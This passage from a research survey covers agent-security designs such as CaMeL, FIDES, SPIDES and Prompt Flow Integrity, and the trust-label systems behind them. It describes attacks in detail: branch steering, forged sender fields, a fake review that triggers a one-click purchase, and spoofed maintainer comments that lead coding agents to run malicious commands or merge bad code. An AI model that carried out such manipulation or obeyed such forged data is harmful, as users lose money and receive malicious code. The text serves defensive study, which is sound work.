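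Later measurements confirm that a fixed plan protects much better against injections than against branch steering. Zingrillo and colleagues found that a dual-LLM agent without data rules blocked all 51 injections from an existing benchmark. On their own benchmark, STEER-Bench, branch steering succeeded against it in 89.5% of cases, compared with 94.4% for an ordinary agent.

### The precedent in memory safety

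Computer security faced a similar problem two decades ago. Programs written in languages such as C often contain bugs that let an attacker overwrite parts of their memory. The usual attack changed an address that determined which code the program ran next, so that it ran the attacker's code. Many defences therefore tried to keep the program on its intended path.

Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005), in *Control-Flow Integrity*, turned that idea into an exact property. Before the program runs, an analysis draws up a graph of all the jumps it may legitimately make, and checks inserted into its code then hold it to that graph. They proved for a simplified machine that in any run

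$$S_0 \to S_1 \to \dots \to S_n,$$

every step either is a move by the attacker, which leaves the program's current position unchanged, or takes the program to a position that the graph allows. In a single move the attacker may rewrite the whole of the program's data memory. The theorem is impressive for that reason, but it also means that a program can satisfy it while the attacker sets every value the program tests.

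Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005), in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, had shown a few months earlier why this matters. They attacked real server programs without diverting them from their normal paths. Their clearest example is a server for SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote computer. The server repeated its login procedure until a variable called `authenticated` changed from 0. A memory bug in the code that received messages let the researchers overwrite this variable. The server then checked their password and correctly found it wrong, but gave them full control of the machine anyway because `authenticated` was no longer 0. For this demonstration, they switched off a checksum test that a complete attack would have had to pass.

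They achieved similar results against FTP, Telnet and web servers by changing a stored user identity, a configuration setting or an input that the program had already checked. In each case they gained the same privileges as an attacker who hijacked the control flow. They concluded that control-flow integrity may not be a "sufficiently accurate approximation of software security". Abadi and colleagues cited this work and acknowledged that their method does not prevent attacks that stay within the allowed graph. A survey by Chong (2025), *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, finds that the threat still has not received an adequate response.

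The `authenticated` variable does the same job as the verdict in the headphone plan. Each is a single value that selects a branch the programmer or planner included for legitimate use, and the program runs exactly as written. Chen and colleagues needed detailed knowledge of each program, and they gave up on the mail server Sendmail because they didn't know it well enough. Similarly, someone who wants to steer an agent has to guess what its plan contains, although a routine such as dismissing cookie notices is easy to guess.

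But the attack by Chen and colleagues relied on a bug that let strangers write to `authenticated`, and fixing it would have stopped the attack without affecting any honest user. A shopping agent is supposed to take the price from the shop, so when the shop gives a false price, there is no bug to fix.

One of their remedies, shortening the time between setting a critical value and using it, partly carries over. They recommended, for instance, resetting `authenticated` to 0 on every pass through the login procedure. For a shopping plan, that would mean reading the total just before paying, as in the more careful version of the headphone plan. But rereading the seller's name or the condition of the headphones would only produce the same false answer.

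The comparison can also overstate the danger of steering. The SSH server already contained a branch that gave control of the whole machine, whereas an agent's plan contains only what the planner thought the task required. An attacker who steers the plan can't get more than that.

### What control-flow integrity still buys

Foerster and colleagues base their case for the design mainly on this limit. In their analysis, one misleading answer to a routine question is enough to send the agent to a malicious site or make the task fail. To steal money, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a transfer or payment, and must falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the recipient's details and the position of the confirm button, while the agent is logged in. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that first reads something private and then sends something out, a combination they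 consider uncommon.

The argument is convincing when the attacker controls an advertisement on an honest site, but much less so when the shop itself is dishonest. Every shopping plan includes a payment, so the agent arrives ready to make one. The shop also owns the whole page, so it doesn't have to falsify two readings consistently, and the real confirm button pays the shop.

A guarantee of no new actions also protects a computer-use agent less than one with specific tools. Control-flow integrity gives the user a useful guarantee if the plan contains `send_email` with a fixed recipient. But if the plan contains `click(find("the accept button"))`, it guarantees only that the agent will click on something. In the cookie attack, the agent made a planned click and reached a site that nobody had planned to visit.

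Foerster and colleagues also point out that a person or a program can inspect a finished plan before it runs. Like the verifier in plan-then-execute, an inspector can't tell from the plan that a shop will lie, but could notice that the headphone plan never checks the final total. Finding such a gap in a 213-line program with 40 branches would take patience. The length is hard to avoid because a plan written without seeing the websites needs fallbacks to cope with them, and those fallbacks also give an attacker more answers to falsify.

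### Steering across several agents

Branch steering also remains possible in Multi-CaMeL, the multi-agent system that Peters-Gill and colleagues published in October 2026. Although the system has a separate channel for untrusted values, such a value can still determine which request one agent sends to another. In their example, a parent agent sends a child agent one query if a tool returns a particular result and a different query otherwise. They classify this as branch steering, not as a violation of control-flow integrity, because both queries were in the plan from the start. They ran their experiments without data rules, so the absence of successful injections in their tests is not evidence about steering.

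Multi-CaMeL's guarantee is weaker than noninterference, a property from research on information flow. Under noninterference, changing the untrusted inputs must not change the probabilities of the agent's visible actions and outputs, except by making a run fail to finish. Multi-CaMeL doesn't satisfy this, according to its own paper. Noninterference would rule out branch steering, but like the strict principle of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, it would also prevent an agent from using a price it had read to decide whether to buy something.

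A fixed plan can go wrong in the same way even when nobody is attacking it. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested their agents on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Giving each agent its own CaMeL planner lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. Most failures occurred because the planner committed to a plan before seeing any data. In several runs, one agent couldn't find records for the requested machine or dates and returned records for a similar machine or nearby dates instead. The parent agent's program, written before that reply arrived, used the wrong data because it had no line to check what the records described.

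## What a trust label on a value records

CaMeL and FIDES have rules about data, which Foerster and colleagues left out of their tests. These rules use information-flow control, which attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along as programs copy and combine the data. Ordinary code then checks the label before the data has an effect, such as a payment.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

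Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduced FIDES at Microsoft. Their simplest scheme for integrity has two labels, trusted ($T$) and untrusted ($U$), in the order

$$T \sqsubseteq U.$$

Data may flow up this order but not down. A trusted value can go wherever an untrusted one can, while an untrusted value can't go where the system requires a trusted one. When a program computes a value from several others, the result takes the highest label among them. This operation is called the join:

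$$T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U, \qquad U \sqcup U = U.$$

Some papers, including *SPA*, put "trusted" at the top and take the lower of two labels, which gives the same result.

In the headphone order, the limit of 60 comes from the user, so it is trusted. The price comes from the web page and stays untrusted after the quarantined model has extracted it. The label of the comparison is therefore

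$$\ell(\text{price} \le 60) = \ell(\text{price}) \sqcup \ell(60) = U \sqcup T = U.$$

The verdict is untrusted even though half of the comparison came from the user.

The verdict also determines whether the agent buys anything. *SPA* accounts for this by giving every branch of a plan the label of the condition that leads to it, so the purchase is untrusted even if the user supplied all of its arguments. Costa and colleagues track only direct flows from one value to another, because they consider a guarantee that also covered the agent's choices too restrictive. But the FIDES planner has to read the verdict before it can choose to buy, and everything it does after that is untrusted.

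A policy turns these labels into a decision. For actions with serious consequences, Costa and colleagues propose the rule

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = T,$$

where $\ell_f$ is the label of the decision to call the tool and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ are the labels of the arguments. One untrusted item is enough to block the call.

### Biba's integrity model

The idea goes back to K. J. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977). Military computer systems already had rules to keep secrets from people without clearance. Biba wanted similar rules to protect information from improper changes.

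In one of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, a program may read anything, but reading less trustworthy data lowers the program's own level. Lecture notes from Purdue University write the rule as

$$i(s) \leftarrow \min(i(s), i(o)),$$

where $i(s)$ is the level of the program and $i(o)$ the level of the data it has read. The program can no longer change anything above its new level. Under this rule, an agent that reads a stranger's review can't go on to make a payment that requires a trusted decision. Narisetty and colleagues interpret CaMeL, FIDES and several related systems as versions of Biba's model.

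Biba had false claims in mind, since his report lists "the supplying of false data" among the ways one part of a system can attack another. But it compares a program with integrity to a person of integrity, who behaves consistently by some standard, though not necessarily a good one. Someone outside the system has to establish that the program behaves properly, and the policy then protects it from tampering. To guard against indirect attacks, such as bad data that arrives through an intermediary, the report requires the system to track the data's original source and the path it took, a history that a trust label briefly summarizes.

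### Hiding and revealing values in FIDES

Applied strictly, the low-water mark would make a browsing agent useless after its first web page. FIDES avoids this by hiding data behind variable names, as Willison's controller does, but it hides only data that would lower the planner's trust level. When the planner passes such a variable to a tool, the tool receives the value with its label. A trusted decision to call a tool can therefore include an untrusted argument. For example, a policy for a messaging tool could require a trusted recipient but allow a message based on a web search.

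If the planner needs information from a variable, it can reveal the value and accept the untrusted label, or it can reveal only a quarantined model's yes/no answer about the value. FIDES records the answer's restricted type in the label. A policy may then allow an untrusted yes/no answer where it would refuse untrusted text, which is a limited form of endorsement.

In one example, the user wants a room at a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the ratings and answers "true", and the planner then reads this answer and books the room. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, but false ratings could also lead the quarantined model to answer "true".

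The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. The checks also lowered the completion rate on banking tasks, from 98.8% to 37.5% for the ordinary agent and from 65.0% to 52.5% for FIDES. Hiding values therefore let FIDES complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. Most of the remaining failures were intentional. Many banking tasks, for instance, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are meant to prevent.

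### CaMeL's capabilities and two payment policies

CaMeL keeps a more detailed record. Its capabilities record where a value originated and who may receive it, according to *SPA*. The verdict on the headphone price would have two sources, the user and the shop's page. The manufacturer's shop might be the only permitted recipient of the user's card number.

Each CaMeL tool can have its own policy about these records. This allows rules that a comparison of two labels can't express, but the protection then depends on somebody writing every policy correctly. For a tool that pays an amount to a payee, two possible policies are:

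```
Policy A: allow the payment only if the payee's account number
          comes from the user or the user's contacts.

Policy B: allow the payment only if the payee, the amount and
          every condition that led to the payment are trusted.
```

Policy A stops a false payee. In an example from *SPA*, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice from Acme. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. SPA stores the label with the number, so a policy can still reject the number on Tuesday, even if no one has noticed that it is wrong.

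Policy B would stop this payment too, but it would also block the headphone purchase and every other purchase that depends on a price from a web page, whether or not the shop was honest.

The choice of policy can matter more than the labels. Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests used a rule for sending money that checked whether the decision to send was trusted but ignored the labels on the arguments, including the payee. A false payee hidden in a variable would have passed this check, so the absence of successful injections in these tests doesn't show whether the system would stop false payees.

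SPA's stricter rule does cover the arguments, but on AgentDojo it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of all runs ended in a rejection, typically because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Only four of 949 attacks had succeeded without the rule, so it had few left to prevent.

### Origin and truth

Suppose an honest shop lists the headphones at $49 and charges $49, while the dishonest shop also lists them at $49 but charges $89. The agent reads both prices from web pages, so both are untrusted. Labels depend on where a value came from and which other values went into it, and the two prices are alike in both respects, so a policy that uses only labels must treat them alike. If the payee is acceptable, Policy A allows both purchases and Policy B blocks both.

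More detailed labels don't solve this problem. CaMeL could record the exact page a value came from, and FIDES can label a value with the set of everyone who might have written it. These labels would distinguish one shop from another, but a single shop's true and false statements would still have the same label.

Trusted values can be false as well:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The user's limit of $60 | An outdated account number in the user's contacts |
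| Untrusted | $49 on the honest shop's page | $49 on the dishonest shop's page |

*Utility Under Attack* (2026), a paper on attacks that plant entries in an agent's memory, argues that a stored memory's label reflects the channel through which it arrived, so an untrusted memory may be accurate and an internal one wrong. The paper points out that this also makes labelling practical, since a system can assign a label without checking whether the content is true. But a defence based on labels can't be complete, because origin is only correlated with malice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly notes that authenticating a signed document "establishes origin rather than safety or correctness".

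An agent can also draw a bad conclusion from trusted data. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change the password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The system treated amounts and dates as trusted and hid the transactions' subject lines. GPT-4o decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password without reading the subject. The policy allowed the change because GPT-4o had used only trusted values.

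### Claims with a known proper source

Labels are much more useful when it is clear where a piece of information should come from. If the user has paid someone before, the account number should come from the user's contacts. A number in an email may be correct too, but the agent doesn't have to judge whether it is, because it can use the one in the contacts.

Costa and colleagues found another such case, where the user asks for a password-reset link from their mailbox. Their agent failed to return the right link because it couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. They suggest a planner that uses labels to return only links from trusted addresses. This would work unless an attacker can forge a trusted address.

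The right source depends on the claim. A shop is the authority on its own prices, but not on whether it belongs to the manufacturer. The user's contacts could settle that, but only if they already include the manufacturer, which is unlikely for a first purchase.

CaMeL's limits on who may receive a value can also help. If the card number may go only to the manufacturer's real web address, the reseller's site can't receive it, but someone has to enter that address beforehand.

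### Labels that spread

Under the join rule, everything computed from a value with a restrictive label also carries that label. As the label spreads, a strict policy blocks more and more harmless actions. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) calls this label creep.

The code of an ordinary program shows which inputs went into a result, but any token a language model has read may weakly affect any later one, as *GIF* (2026) explains. A cautious system therefore has to give the model's output the labels of everything the model has read. In *Kairos* (2026), anything the agent writes to its stored state also inherits the combined labels of everything it read beforehand, so the agent can't remove a label by saving a value and loading it again.

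Gregory and colleagues simulated label creep in systems with several agents, without running any language models. They gave the agents tasks of up to 20 tool calls, labeled some calls "sensitive", and counted how many calls introduced that label or ran under it. Their labels concern secrecy, but integrity labels spread by the same kind of rule.

The labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because messages no longer left their labels on the agents in between. Systems with a larger share of the possible direct links tended to have lower losses (a rank correlation of −0.96). Adding more agents or giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also helped. But labels still spread in the best arrangement, in which every pair of agents that needed to communicate had a direct link.

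More precise tracking is another option. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with its own tracker, NeuroTaint. In 140 scenarios where no untrusted data had reached the action, FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 and NeuroTaint in one. In 40 other scenarios, the data had influenced the agent's choices without being copied into the action. FIDES, which tracks only direct flows, missed 23 of these, and NeuroTaint missed three.

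*Sightline* (2026) presents a method that estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. On an agent running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes.

Such methods could let a strict policy allow many harmless actions it would otherwise block, but not the headphone purchase. The price on the page determined whether the agent bought the headphones, so even a perfect tracker would label the purchase untrusted.

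### One label for a page with many authors

Designers also have to decide how much of a page one label should cover. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes SOPGuard, which labels everything the agent reads from a page with the page's web origin (its protocol, host name and port). This separates the manufacturer's real site from a copy at another address. But customer reviews and advertisements on a shop's page get the same label as the shop's own text.

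*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with giving a whole page one trust label. If the system trusts the page, a malicious review can trigger a purchase, but if it distrusts the page, the user has to approve every consequential action. SPIDES therefore labels individual elements. On an example page for earbuds, it labels the heading with the product's name and its price of £79 as trusted. It labels a review that contains an injection as untrusted, so the agent sees only a variable in its place.

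An experiment on 28 linked test websites compared SPIDES with SOPGuard, under the harsh assumption that the attacker dictates the model's output whenever the model has read untrusted content. SPIDES blocked every attack, whereas 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks.

Working out who wrote each element of a web page is difficult. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) reports on 1,270 pages, where the browser's records missed 58.7% of the elements that came from third parties. Many sites run scripts from other companies, and whatever those scripts add to the page appears to come from the site itself. On 836 of the pages, such scripts also modified the site's own elements. An advertiser's script could therefore change a shop's price, and the browser would still attribute the price to the shop.

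Even perfect attribution would only separate the shop's statements from other people's. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) calls a region of a page user-generated if anyone except the site's operator can change what it displays, and operator-controlled otherwise. The dishonest shop wrote the false $49 on its own page, so it would be labeled operator-controlled, the more trusted of the two labels. The design relies on the agent visiting only trusted addresses, which should not include a dishonest shop's.

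Designers also label the same kind of content differently. *Secure-CUA* (2026) marks product names, descriptions and specifications on its test shopping site as untrusted, along with the reviews, whereas SPIDES marks the product name in its earbuds example as trusted. Both choices can be right, because the label depends on who can write the text. A shop that writes its own catalogue can vouch for it, but on a marketplace the sellers may write the listings.

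### Who assigns the first label

The rules for combining labels need initial labels to work from. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specifies how to assign these. The systems generally label whatever the user enters as trusted, even though the user may have pasted it from a malicious page. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

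In SPIDES, the user keeps a list of trusted sites, which can start from a public reputation database, and the operators of those sites label the elements on their pages. On all other sites, SPIDES treats everything as untrusted and ignores any labels the operator supplies. This is sensible because a dishonest shop would mark its own claims as trusted. But on a listed site, any element without a label counts as trusted. If the reseller's shop got onto the list, its false price, name and description would be trusted by default.

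Many operators may never label their pages. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) tests whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 can do it for them. The model gets the page's structure and a short description of the site, for example that its listings come from third-party sellers. The researchers remove all text first so that an injection on the page can't influence the labelling. *Prismata* (2026), which has a similar aim, works through the page's nested elements and tries to settle each one's label before the labelling model reads any text an attacker might have written. These precautions protect the labels from manipulation, but they also prevent the model from detecting suspicious values, such as a suspicious price, when it assigns the labels.

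For their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The tests therefore show only whether the policies work when the labels are right. Outside a benchmark, nobody has a list of the fields that attackers will use.

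## Tests with forged sources

A trust label only helps if the system keeps track of who wrote what. Ordinary agents leave this to the model, which receives the trusted and untrusted parts of an email or web page together in one text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) tests attacks that exploit this. The attacks supply false data rather than instructions, and the agent carries on with the user's task. The study is therefore the closest measurement so far of how the structural designs cope with false data, although it covers only data that misrepresents its own source.

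### How the forgery works

An email tool returns each message to the model as a set of named fields, separated by punctuation such as quotation marks and braces. The email service fills in the sender's address, while the sender controls the subject and the body. An attacker can write a body that imitates these fields and punctuation, so that part of it looks like another email from somebody else. A program that parses the data by exact rules still finds one email, but a language model may interpret it as two and attribute the extra one to the forged sender.

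Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. They distinguish trusted data, which the tool or the agent's software generates, from untrusted data, which outsiders can write. The sender's address is trusted in this sense, and so is the number by which a browsing agent refers to a button. Two formulas contrast the attack with instruction injection, their name for prompt injection as defined earlier. For instruction injection they write

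$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx_{\text{II}} \text{LLM}(I \,\|\, D_A, (D_T, D_U)),$$

and for agent data injection

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx_{\text{ADI}} \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A, D_U)).$$

LLM is the model, which takes instructions $I$ from the developer and the user, trusted data $D_T$ and untrusted data $D_U$, and outputs tool calls or an answer. $D_A$ is the attacker's text, and $\|$ means that this text is inside whatever precedes the sign. The left-hand sides are identical because in both cases the attacker can write only into untrusted data. The sign $\approx$ means that the model's output is almost the same as for the input on the right, and its subscript identifies the attack. The model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions under instruction injection, and part of the trusted data under agent data injection.

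The researchers first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google outside any agent. The 157 test cases were based on emails, calendars, GitHub comments, web pages and similar data. When the data was in JSON, a common format for tool results, the models gave the attacker's answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks. When it was a text outline of a web page, they did so in 33.3% to 100%.

The imitation didn't have to be exact. With GPT-5.2, replacing the quotation marks with an unrelated symbol lowered the success rate on JSON only from 41.8% to 38.8%. A filter therefore has to remove many characters, which also damages web addresses and file paths that the agent needs. Such a filter cut the success rate to at most 3.0% on JSON and 26.7% on web pages, but it also lowered the models' accuracy on harmless questions about web pages from at least 97.8% to between 67.2% and 80.6%.

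### Demonstrations on real agents

In the shopping demonstration, the shop is honest and the attacker posts a product review. The browsing agent works from an outline of the page in which every button has a number. Part of the review imitates the outline's line for a "Read More" button but uses the number of the shop's real "Buy Now" button. When the user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model tries to click "Read More" to open the rest of the text. The agent's software looks up the number in its own table and clicks "Buy Now".

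The attack worked against Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser. In *Agent Data Injection*, a post on the laboratory's website, Choi reports that a single fake review led Claude's agent to place a one-click order, and that the attack still worked with Claude Opus 4.8. It failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

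The researchers also attacked three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one demonstration, the user asks the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a GitHub discussion. An outsider posts a comment that looks like the maintainer's and recommends a malicious command. In another, the user asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looks good. The attacker writes the description of the change to look like the agent's own record of fetching the code, with harmless code in place of the real change. The agent concludes that it has already seen the code and merges the malicious version.

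Claude in Chrome and the coding agents asked the user for approval before they acted, but the dialogs gave the user little chance of noticing the attack. Claude in Chrome showed the website's name but not which element it would click or why, so a purchase looked like any other click. Claude Code showed the command that would install a malicious package, with an explanation from the deceived model that repeated the attacker's false claim that the maintainer had suggested it. The dialog for the merge showed the number of the proposed change but nothing about its content. A developer could have checked the code separately, but would then have been doing the agent's work.

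Choi and colleagues infer from these dialogs that users would probably approve, but they didn't test this on users. Better wording might have exposed the shopping attack. The agent's software knew which button the number belonged to, so ordinary code could have written "Buy Now" in the dialog. This wouldn't have exposed the malicious package, because the dialog already showed the true command and the lie was about who had recommended it.

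### The designs on AgentDojo

To test defences, Choi and colleagues took 96 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo and wrote 108 attacks that each forge a trusted record inside an untrusted field. They also ran AgentDojo's 935 existing instruction injections for comparison. Every agent used GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had already trained to resist instructions in outside data. An attack succeeded if it produced the attacker's intended tool call, change or answer.

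| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | Ordinary ReAct loop | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Screens incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | A planner assigns steps to separate executor agents | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Adds an unpredictable code to each field's name | 28.7% |
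| CaMeL without policies | Fixed program and quarantined model | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | Adds labels and rules about data | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against rules for the task | 22.2% |
| Strict CaMeL | Also tracks indirect influence, such as through a condition | 0% |

Instruction injection against GPT-5.2 succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts under any of these set-ups, and in 0.2% with no added defence. A developer who tested only for instruction injection would conclude that the model hardly needed further protection.

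The two screening tools failed because the forgeries lacked the features the tools detect. Prompt Guard, which detects injected instructions, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 forgeries. AlignmentCheck compares the agent's actions with the user's request, and the forgeries led to actions that fit the request. It flagged 14 forgeries for human review but identified the false data as the reason in only one case.

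IsolateGPT is a plan-then-execute design, so it doesn't secure the data that passes between steps. Choi and colleagues suspect that it helped slightly because an executor with a single job attends more closely to the expected format. CaMeL without policies did better, but the forged text still led its quarantined model to extract wrong values.

The policies should have caught many of these values, but the researchers found that CaMeL's code lost the untrusted label when the quarantined model returned its result, so a forged value could pass the policy check. They considered this a bug and reported it to CaMeL's developers. The difference between 25.0% and 23.1% is two attacks out of 108, so the normal policies had almost no effect in this test. Because the implementation was faulty, the result doesn't show how well a corrected version would perform.

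Strict CaMeL stopped all the attacks without having to recognise a forgery. When labels depend on what a model has read, they stay the same even if the model wrongly attributes a name in the body of an email to the email service. However, a sender's address also becomes untrusted, even when the model extracts it correctly. Without any attack, strict CaMeL completed only 36.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the agent with no added defence. Choi and colleagues had extended the policies to cover the agent's final answer, which may account for part of the difference.

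Progent and randomised field names disrupted ordinary tasks much less, and the agent completed 81.4% and 83.3% of them respectively. Progent blocked an attack when its rules restricted the argument that the attacker had changed, but the rules often left that argument unrestricted. Randomised field names make a forged field recognisable because the attacker can't predict the random codes in them. In the tests without an agent, these codes had reduced the attacks' success rate on JSON to at most 3.0%. The attacks that still worked on AgentDojo mostly added an invented item to a list, such as a payment in a transaction history. When the user asked for the total, the agent added up everything in the list, including the invented payment, even though its fields had the wrong code.

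### Prompt Flow Integrity and data injection

Three of the same researchers had already described a broader attack, which they call data injection, in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025). The attacker provides malicious data without any explicit instruction, and the agent uses it because the user's request leads the agent to that data. This attack doesn't require a forged source.

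They divide these attacks by what the data influences. In an unsafe data flow, the data ends up in a tool's arguments or in the answer. For example, a user asks for an email that summarises the news, and the email includes false information or a phishing link from a fake article. In an unsafe control flow, the data determines the agent's next action. For example, a user might ask the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the agent finds a fake one. The fake article resembles the false price of the headphones much more than a forged sender does, because the agent can know that the article came from the web and still pass on what it says.

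Their defence, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), hides untrusted data from a trusted agent, much as the dual-LLM pattern does, and alerts the user before such data reaches a sensitive tool or the final answer. Across four models and two benchmarks, data injection affected 34.0% to 89.5% of tasks without a defence and none with PFI. IsolateGPT performed poorly here too. On AgentDojo, prompt injection or data injection succeeded on 72.2% of tasks with IsolateGPT, compared with 81.4% without a defence.

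Kim and colleagues reported zero successful attacks against PFI, but they counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever the system warned the user, who might then refuse. PFI bases its alerts on where data comes from, so a true article would trigger the same alert. The system averaged 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, and Kim and colleagues concede that users may lack the expertise to judge alerts or may approve them blindly. The result therefore shows that no untrusted data reached a sensitive operation without a warning, but not that users would have rejected the fake article.

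### When the origin is known and the claim is still false

In the 2026 attacks, the true origin was available. The email service had recorded who sent the message, and the browsing agent's software had a correct table of buttons. The model misread the data, so a system can prevent this error by having ordinary code read the origin instead.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses code to list recipients and account numbers from the fields in which tools return them, before the model sees any text. If an address or account appears only in free text, the system normally refuses to send anything there unless the user named it. A forged sender in the body of an email would therefore not be added to the list. In tests with three models on AgentDojo, no instruction injection in the benchmark's standard form redirected an action to the attacker, but Lim and colleagues didn't test agent data injection.

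Labeling individual fields can also help. In an example from *Causality Laundering* (2026), an address book returns a contact whose name is trusted but whose email address came from an outsider. A check that treats the contact as a single unit allows a message to that address, while one that labels each field separately blocks it.

Such methods would help the headphone buyer against some attackers. If a reviewer on an honest shop's site imitated the shop's price line, labels on individual page elements could identify the text as part of a review. But they would not help against the dishonest reseller, which writes the false $49 in the price field of its own page, where the label is correct.

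Both studies leave this case out. Choi and colleagues assume that the websites and tools are honest and that only the content other people add to them is malicious. Lim and colleagues exclude tool providers that write an attacker's values into their own identity fields. The 0% for strict CaMeL therefore isn't evidence that it can tell a false price from a true one. Strict CaMeL might well block the headphone purchase whether or not the shop was honest.

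*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, distinguishes prompt injection from misinformation by the source's authority. Outside content counts as prompt injection if it is an attempt to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. A false claim about something the source does have authority over is misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect. In one of the study's cases, the user has told the agent to rely on a marketplace's order record, which authorises a refund of only $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence in a dispute claiming a refund of $1,074.99.

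All 90 cases in the benchmark have a record or procedure of this kind that settles the matter, and labels work well under those conditions. Averaged over five models, 1.3% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL with a label on each field, compared with 17.0% without a defence. However, CaMeL again completed far fewer ordinary tasks than the undefended agent, 13.3% compared with 95.3%. Progent lowered the attack success rate only to 15.4%, because the attacks mostly changed values in tool calls that the task required anyway.

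The same benchmark shows that a false statement can be harder to filter out than a demand. One defence, taken from the DRIFT system, uses a model to remove suspicious passages before the agent reads them. With this filter in place, attacks that directly demanded the harmful result succeeded in 2.4% of cases, compared with 12.1% for attacks that misstated the current situation.

By this standard, the reseller's $49 figure is misinformation, while its claim to be the manufacturer's shop goes beyond its authority. But the user never named a record that could show who runs the shop, so the good result for labels would apply to that claim only if somebody supplied such a record.

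A small experiment directly compares a forged source with a false record, though it concerns fake warnings rather than purchases. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted false compliance warnings in documents to make agents abandon legitimate tasks. The agents were told to check such warnings against official records. On 15 document tasks, three models stopped in 0%, 27% and 0% of cases when a tag correctly marked the warning as coming from an untrusted source. Forging the tag made little difference (0%, 20% and 7%), although it had more effect on one model in a second set of tasks. When Xiao also altered the official record, the models stopped in 93% to 100% of cases, which was the correct response to what the altered record said.

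## Letting untrusted values count: endorsement and user approval

If a policy requires every value behind a payment to be trusted, it blocks legitimate purchases as well as dishonest ones. Designers therefore need to let some untrusted values influence a purchase, either by writing an exception into the plan or by asking the user for approval. Both methods may let a false value through as easily as a true one.

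### Noninterference

The strict policy enforces noninterference, the property that Multi-CaMeL doesn't satisfy. Let $t$ be the trusted input, such as the user's request, and let $u$ and $u'$ be two versions of the untrusted web page. An agent $A$ satisfies noninterference if, for every action $a$ that has to be trusted,

$$\Pr[A(t,u)=a]=\Pr[A(t,u')=a].$$

The equation compares probabilities because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If the equation holds, even an attacker who writes the whole page cannot influence these actions.

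*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a version of this for every program in the LLMbda calculus, the formal language that rebuilds CaMeL's design. The proof checker Lean verified the theorem. Because some runs may not finish, the theorem allows the outcome probabilities for any two pages to differ by at most the average of the two runs' chances of not finishing. An agent that always finishes must therefore satisfy the equation exactly.

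Noninterference is too strict for a shopping agent, because the decision to buy should depend on the price. If one honest shop sells the headphones for $49 and another for $79, noninterference requires the agent to be equally likely to buy from either, whatever the user's spending limit.

### Endorsement

Endorsement is a deliberate step that lets an untrusted value count as trusted for a stated purpose. In one example from Garby and colleagues, an agent sorts an incoming email into one of a few categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The email tool accepts only trusted subjects, but the category is untrusted because it comes from a quarantined model that has read a stranger's email. The program therefore endorses the category before it sends the reply.

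The calculus has an `endorse` command for this purpose. Let $c$ be the label of the conditions that led the program to the command. When the program endorses a value $v$ as trusted, the result has the label

$$\ell(\text{endorse}(v)) = c \sqcup T = c.$$

An endorsed value is therefore only as trusted as the decision to endorse it. The command doesn't change the value or make secret data public. A second theorem shows that secrets stay protected no matter how the program uses endorsement or what the attacker writes.

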